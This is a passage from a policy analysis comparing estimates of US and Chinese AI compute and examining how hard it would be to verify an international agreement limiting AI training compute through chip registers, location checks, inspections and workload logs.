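The first row matches Epoch AI's ownership figure, which covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold through official channels. Epoch AI's estimates for those chips add up to about 1.13 million, or 5.7% of 20 million. The "just over 5%" was slightly lower, probably because the world total was too high. In mid-April, Epoch AI (2026) found and corrected a double count of about a million of Oracle's H100e.

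The world total also leaves out some Chinese chips. It covers the leading designers that *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) tracks, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. ChinaTalk compared a Chinese total that includes nine smaller designers with a world total that doesn't. Adding those designers' 204,000 H100e to the world total, as the table does from the second row on, makes almost no difference.

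The customs figure of about 10% counts chips by location, so it should be close to the table's third row if it includes smuggled chips and to the second if it doesn't. It is closer to the third row, which would be exactly 10% with Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate. This suggests that customs records include many of the smuggled chips, which makes sense if Chinese buyers declare them openly when they arrive. If so, the possible upper limit of 15% mentioned earlier is too high, because it assumes that the records include none of them. But the match is only suggestive, because the customs figure runs to mid-2026 and the table stops at the end of 2025.

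The world total is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so dividing a Chinese total from September 2026 by a world total from December 2025 would roughly double China's apparent share. China's official total grew 146% in the year to September, almost the same rate as the world's, which would have kept its share steady. But Epoch AI finds that China's share by ownership has fallen over time, and that the United States took a larger share of new compute in early 2026 than before. These findings are consistent with the official figure if some of the official growth came from better counting.

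Two other shares given earlier measure different things. The 15% from Pilz and colleagues is a share of the supercomputers they could identify, and the 18% from 何 is a share of the number of chips.

The size of the American lead also depends on whether compute is counted by ownership, location or use. Five American companies alone own about 12 times as much compute as China does. The United States has about seven times as much compute within its borders as China has. Americans use at most six times as much as Chinese companies do, and that upper limit assumes Americans use every chip in the world that Chinese companies don't.

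### Errors in the American total

American estimates are less uncertain in percentage terms than Chinese ones, but they can be off by more chips. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provide almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The top of that interval is about 1.5 times the bottom, compared with 2.7 times for ChinaTalk's Chinese total. But the interval is 1.4 million H100e wide, which is more than Epoch AI's entire "China" category. The Oracle error of about a million was nearly as large as that category, but it changed the world total by only 5%.

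Epoch AI's interval for CoreWeave is 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. That is too narrow, for the reason given earlier, but no Chinese owner of similar size has an estimate nearly as precise.

Many errors in estimates of American compute are also about which company has a chip. If Epoch AI assigns 100,000 of Microsoft's H100s to Meta, both companies' totals are wrong, but the American total doesn't change. A mistake about smuggling, however, changes China's total. Errors in the American total come mostly from estimates of the price and number of chips sold worldwide, and from chips that American companies keep in other countries. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't track where chips are located.

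The uncertainty in the ratio between the two countries depends on the percentage error in each total. If 72% of the world's 20 million H100e was in the United States at the end of 2025, the American total was 14.4 million, about eight times the 1.82 million inside China. An error of up to 15% either way in the American total would put the ratio between 6.7 and 9.1. The Chinese total could be from about 1.4 to 2.7 million even if the errors in legal imports, smuggling and domestic production are unrelated, which would put the ratio between 5.3 and 10.4.

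## Whether unequal visibility undermines limits on AI compute

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI compute, each would want to know whether the other was complying. A Chinese official could read SpaceX's filing, look up turbine permits in Mississippi and add up five companies' capital spending. An American official would have satellite images, a national total with no published list of sites, and smuggling estimates that vary more than fivefold. Public documents would therefore be likely to reveal an American breach but might not reveal a Chinese one, so the same limit would bind the United States more tightly.

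This could go wrong even if China complied. American officials who couldn't confirm that might assume the worst and pull out.

### Who argues this, and from what history

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the argument most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They say American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without changing anything an inspector could count.

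The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, favours talks but opposes binding limits. It cites two historical warnings. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Senator Richard Blumenthal also expressed distrust, telling Semafor he wasn't sure that China was "a trustworthy partner", though his stated fear was theft of intellectual property.

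Of these precedents, only the Soviet one is mainly about hidden violations. Japan left openly. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, but they say the other parties knew about those and did nothing, so enforcement failed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so it is stronger evidence against unverified agreements than against verified ones.

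Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States deny China chips, software and cloud access, including "the chips already in the wild". That policy also requires knowing where the chips are, and they admit that current enforcement is leaky. But they have a point that a leaky export control still slows China somewhat, while a country that limits its own compute may gain nothing if its rival evades the limit.

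### How few chips a large training run needs

Many proposals would limit the number of operations that a developer may use to train one model. The number of operations in a training run is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

If 100,000 H100s run for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the total is:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million = about 3 × 10^26

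An agreement would also have to specify the numerical precision, since the total would double for 8-bit operations.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The 100,000 chips in the example would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

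The table shows how many H100e a 90-day run of each size would need at the same 40%, and how much IT power they would use. The power figures use the ratios given earlier for Abilene's Nvidia chips and Horinger's Huawei chips.

| Operations | H100e needed | IT power, Nvidia chips | IT power, Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 3 MW | 7 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 26 MW | 68 MW |
| 3 × 10^26 | 98,000 | 79 MW | 205 MW |
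| 1.5 × 10^27 | 488,000 | 394 MW | 1,024 MW |

The first row matters because Anthropic has since June recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A 10^25 run would need only about 18 racks, each with 72 Blackwell GPUs.

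Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled compute spans about 1.3 million H100e, enough for 40 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each, or 400 of 10^25. Narrowing the interval wouldn't help much, since even its lower end of 290,000 H100e would be enough for about nine of the larger runs.

Estimates like these are still good enough to rank the two countries. The United States has roughly eight times as much compute within its borders as China, so a 50% error in the Chinese total wouldn't change the order. But an analyst would need a total accurate to within 2% to notice that 32,500 H100e were missing from China's 1.82 million, and one accurate to within about 0.2% to notice the same amount missing from the American total. Nobody has estimates that good for either country. Even for CoreWeave, the best-documented owner, the interval is wider than the amount of compute needed for a 10^26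 run.

backslashN calls Anthropic's statement "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them was under watch. If 32,500 H100e are enough, that assumption looks doubtful.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, is less pessimistic. He notes that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10^26, and says it matters how much compute the dangerous abilities need. But he guesses that new methods have cut the compute needed for a given model by about two-thirds. If that is right, a limit set at 3 × 10^26 to prevent a particular level of ability would already have to fall to 10^26, and it would keep falling toward amounts of compute that are easier to hide.

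### American developers are hard to see into as well

Epoch AI's data on who uses compute covers five American developers and no Chinese ones. These are its estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
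| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A Chinese reader therefore has a starting point that an American reader lacks for DeepSeek or ByteDance. But the estimates are based on limited evidence. Of the five, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its total power capacity over time, reporting 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes Anthropic's capacity, about 1.4 gigawatts, from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. That is nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips, but public records don't show whether it did either.

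For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main problem is that their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, and it isn't clear that their AI labs use even half of it.

It is even harder to find out how developers use the chips, because they generally keep their training compute secret from competitors. McCandlish said outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Nesov had guessed that training one recent generation of Claude took 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but he halved his estimate after the announcement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

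The difference in visibility is large for buildings, purchases and national totals, but much smaller for training runs. If the limit applied to training runs, neither government could check the other's compliance from public records. The United States would still be more exposed, because its developers' employees can talk to reporters and its courts can force companies to hand over documents.

### How much China could gain by hiding chips

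Even the top of ChinaTalk's range for China, 4.8 million H100e including rented chips, is less than a quarter of the world's compute. Even so, how much hidden chips would matter depends on the kind of limit. If both countries froze their stocks at the end-2025 level and China had hidden an extra million H100e, the United States would still have about five times as much compute as China. But if the agreement allowed each country 2 million, the United States would have to give up or switch off most of its chips, and the same hidden million would put China 50% ahead.

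China could also concentrate its chips. The 1.82 million H100e inside the country are only slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so a single Chinese project that controlled all of them would have about as much compute as the largest American developer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a less extreme case, in which one Chinese project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American one has 15–20%. It thought the United States would keep a modest lead.

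Without a limit, hidden chips would soon matter less. In an analysis that Anthropic cited, Huawei is projected to produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. But a limit that stopped both countries from adding chips would also stop the American growth that makes a hidden stockpile less important.

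China's dependence on foreign parts somewhat limits how many chips it could make in secret. The AI Futures Project didn't expect China to have a fully domestic supply chain before 2030. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 880,000 H100e in 2026, about 380,000 of them with foreign high-bandwidth memory. The foreign suppliers know roughly how much of that memory they shipped. The other 500,000 H100e, which probably use Chinese memory, would be enough for 15 simultaneous training runs of 10^26. Supply records can therefore rule out a secret Chinese stockpile as large as America's, but not a secret training run.

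Satellites, too, can reveal very large training runs more easily than smaller ones. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations to train. On chips like Horinger's, a 90-day run of that size would need about a gigawatt, six times what Horinger has now, and would be very hard to hide at one site. A 10^26 run would need only 68 megawatts, and surveys easily miss sites below about 100 megawatts. It could also use part of a larger, known data center.

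The replies are therefore much stronger against the fear that China could secretly catch up in total compute than against the fear that it could secretly train one powerful model.

### What verification would add

Most published proposals don't depend on public records to enforce a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China set limits on training and track AI chips to enforce them. It relies on declarations, registers, inspections and whistleblowers because satellites and spying wouldn't be enough. Relying on whistleblowers would bring back some of the inequality in visibility, since reporting a violation is presumably much more dangerous in China.

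| Measure | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | a government's own list of sites and chips | anything left off the list |
| Chip register | the owner and location of each chip | chips that nobody registered |
| Location checks | evidence that a chip is where its owner says | chips without the feature |
| Inspections | a physical count at a site | sites that inspectors don't know about |
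| Workload logs | what declared chips were doing | undeclared chips |

A register is easiest to start with new chips, because the manufacturer knows how many it made. For older chips, inspectors could compare sales records with what owners declare. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If owners accounted for 99% of that, the missing 130,000 H100e would still be enough for four runs of 10^26. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is about 5% of Nvidia's total, so the initial gap could be much larger unless Chinese owners declared their smuggled chips. They might want a promise that the US wouldn't sanction them for doing so. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese declarations, which they could partly check against foreign memory sales.

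Random sampling makes a register cheaper to check. If 5% of the registered chips were missing, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^59). The Center for a New American Security has proposed a register with random sampling at a cost of $12 million, according to the AI Futures Project. But sampling can't find a chip that was never on the register, and owners can deceive inspectors, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case.

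Location checks could make that kind of deception harder. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A chip in Beijing therefore couldn't pass for one in Johor, as long as nobody had copied its secret key.

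The main American bill on tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require location verification on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law, and exporters would have to report diverted chips. A House version followed the same month, but neither had become law by the end of 2025. The bill is meant to enforce American export controls, so it wouldn't cover Huawei's chips or give China information about chips in the United States.

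*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence to find undeclared chips. They would search suspect sites for hidden rooms and use infrared images, social media posts, and records from companies that supply specialised data center parts. According to the paper, these methods would work less well at sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden and have strong security.

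*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more hopeful about data centers that inspectors can enter. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it concludes that verifying rules for them appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One of its schemes would need special verification hardware that still has to be built and installed in the data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumes that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat in secret, but it covers only detection, not enforcement, so it doesn't address the Versailles problem of nobody acting on violations that everyone knew about.

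An agreement limiting AI compute would need inspectors. AMC Insights (2026), a blog at Uppsala University, found that the parties to past treaties most often inspected each other, while other treaties created a new organisation or used an existing one. It suggests a three-layer mixture for AI. Mutual inspection would directly reduce the difference in visibility by putting American inspectors in Ulanqab, but Chinese inspectors would also see more of Abilene.

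Logs would show what declared chips were doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every workload and publish how they divide their compute between research, serving customers and other uses. They say their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error for OpenAI would be about 105,000 H100e, enough for three 10^26 FLOP runs at once. That is far smaller than the error in outside estimates, but still too large to rule out a prohibited run. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a draft scheme for rivals to check what is happening inside each other's data centers, though many parts of it still need extensive work.

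Governments could also limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures, but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic prefers to test finished models and give independent evaluators access to its internal processes. Either approach would make unequal visibility a bigger problem for an agreement with China, because satellites and customs records reveal nothing about a model's loss or abilities.

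No combination of these measures would remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much to accept. The magazine War on the Rocks compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the American and Soviet governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side based its figure on political judgment rather than seismology, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest training runs, but it would then leave out most of this year's Claude models.

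How much doubt is tolerable also depends on the alternative to an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants governments to try for global coordination while taking seriously how hard verification is. In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and said the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. On that view, an imperfect agreement with China may be worth the risk of some cheating, because the United States couldn't slow down long enough on its own.
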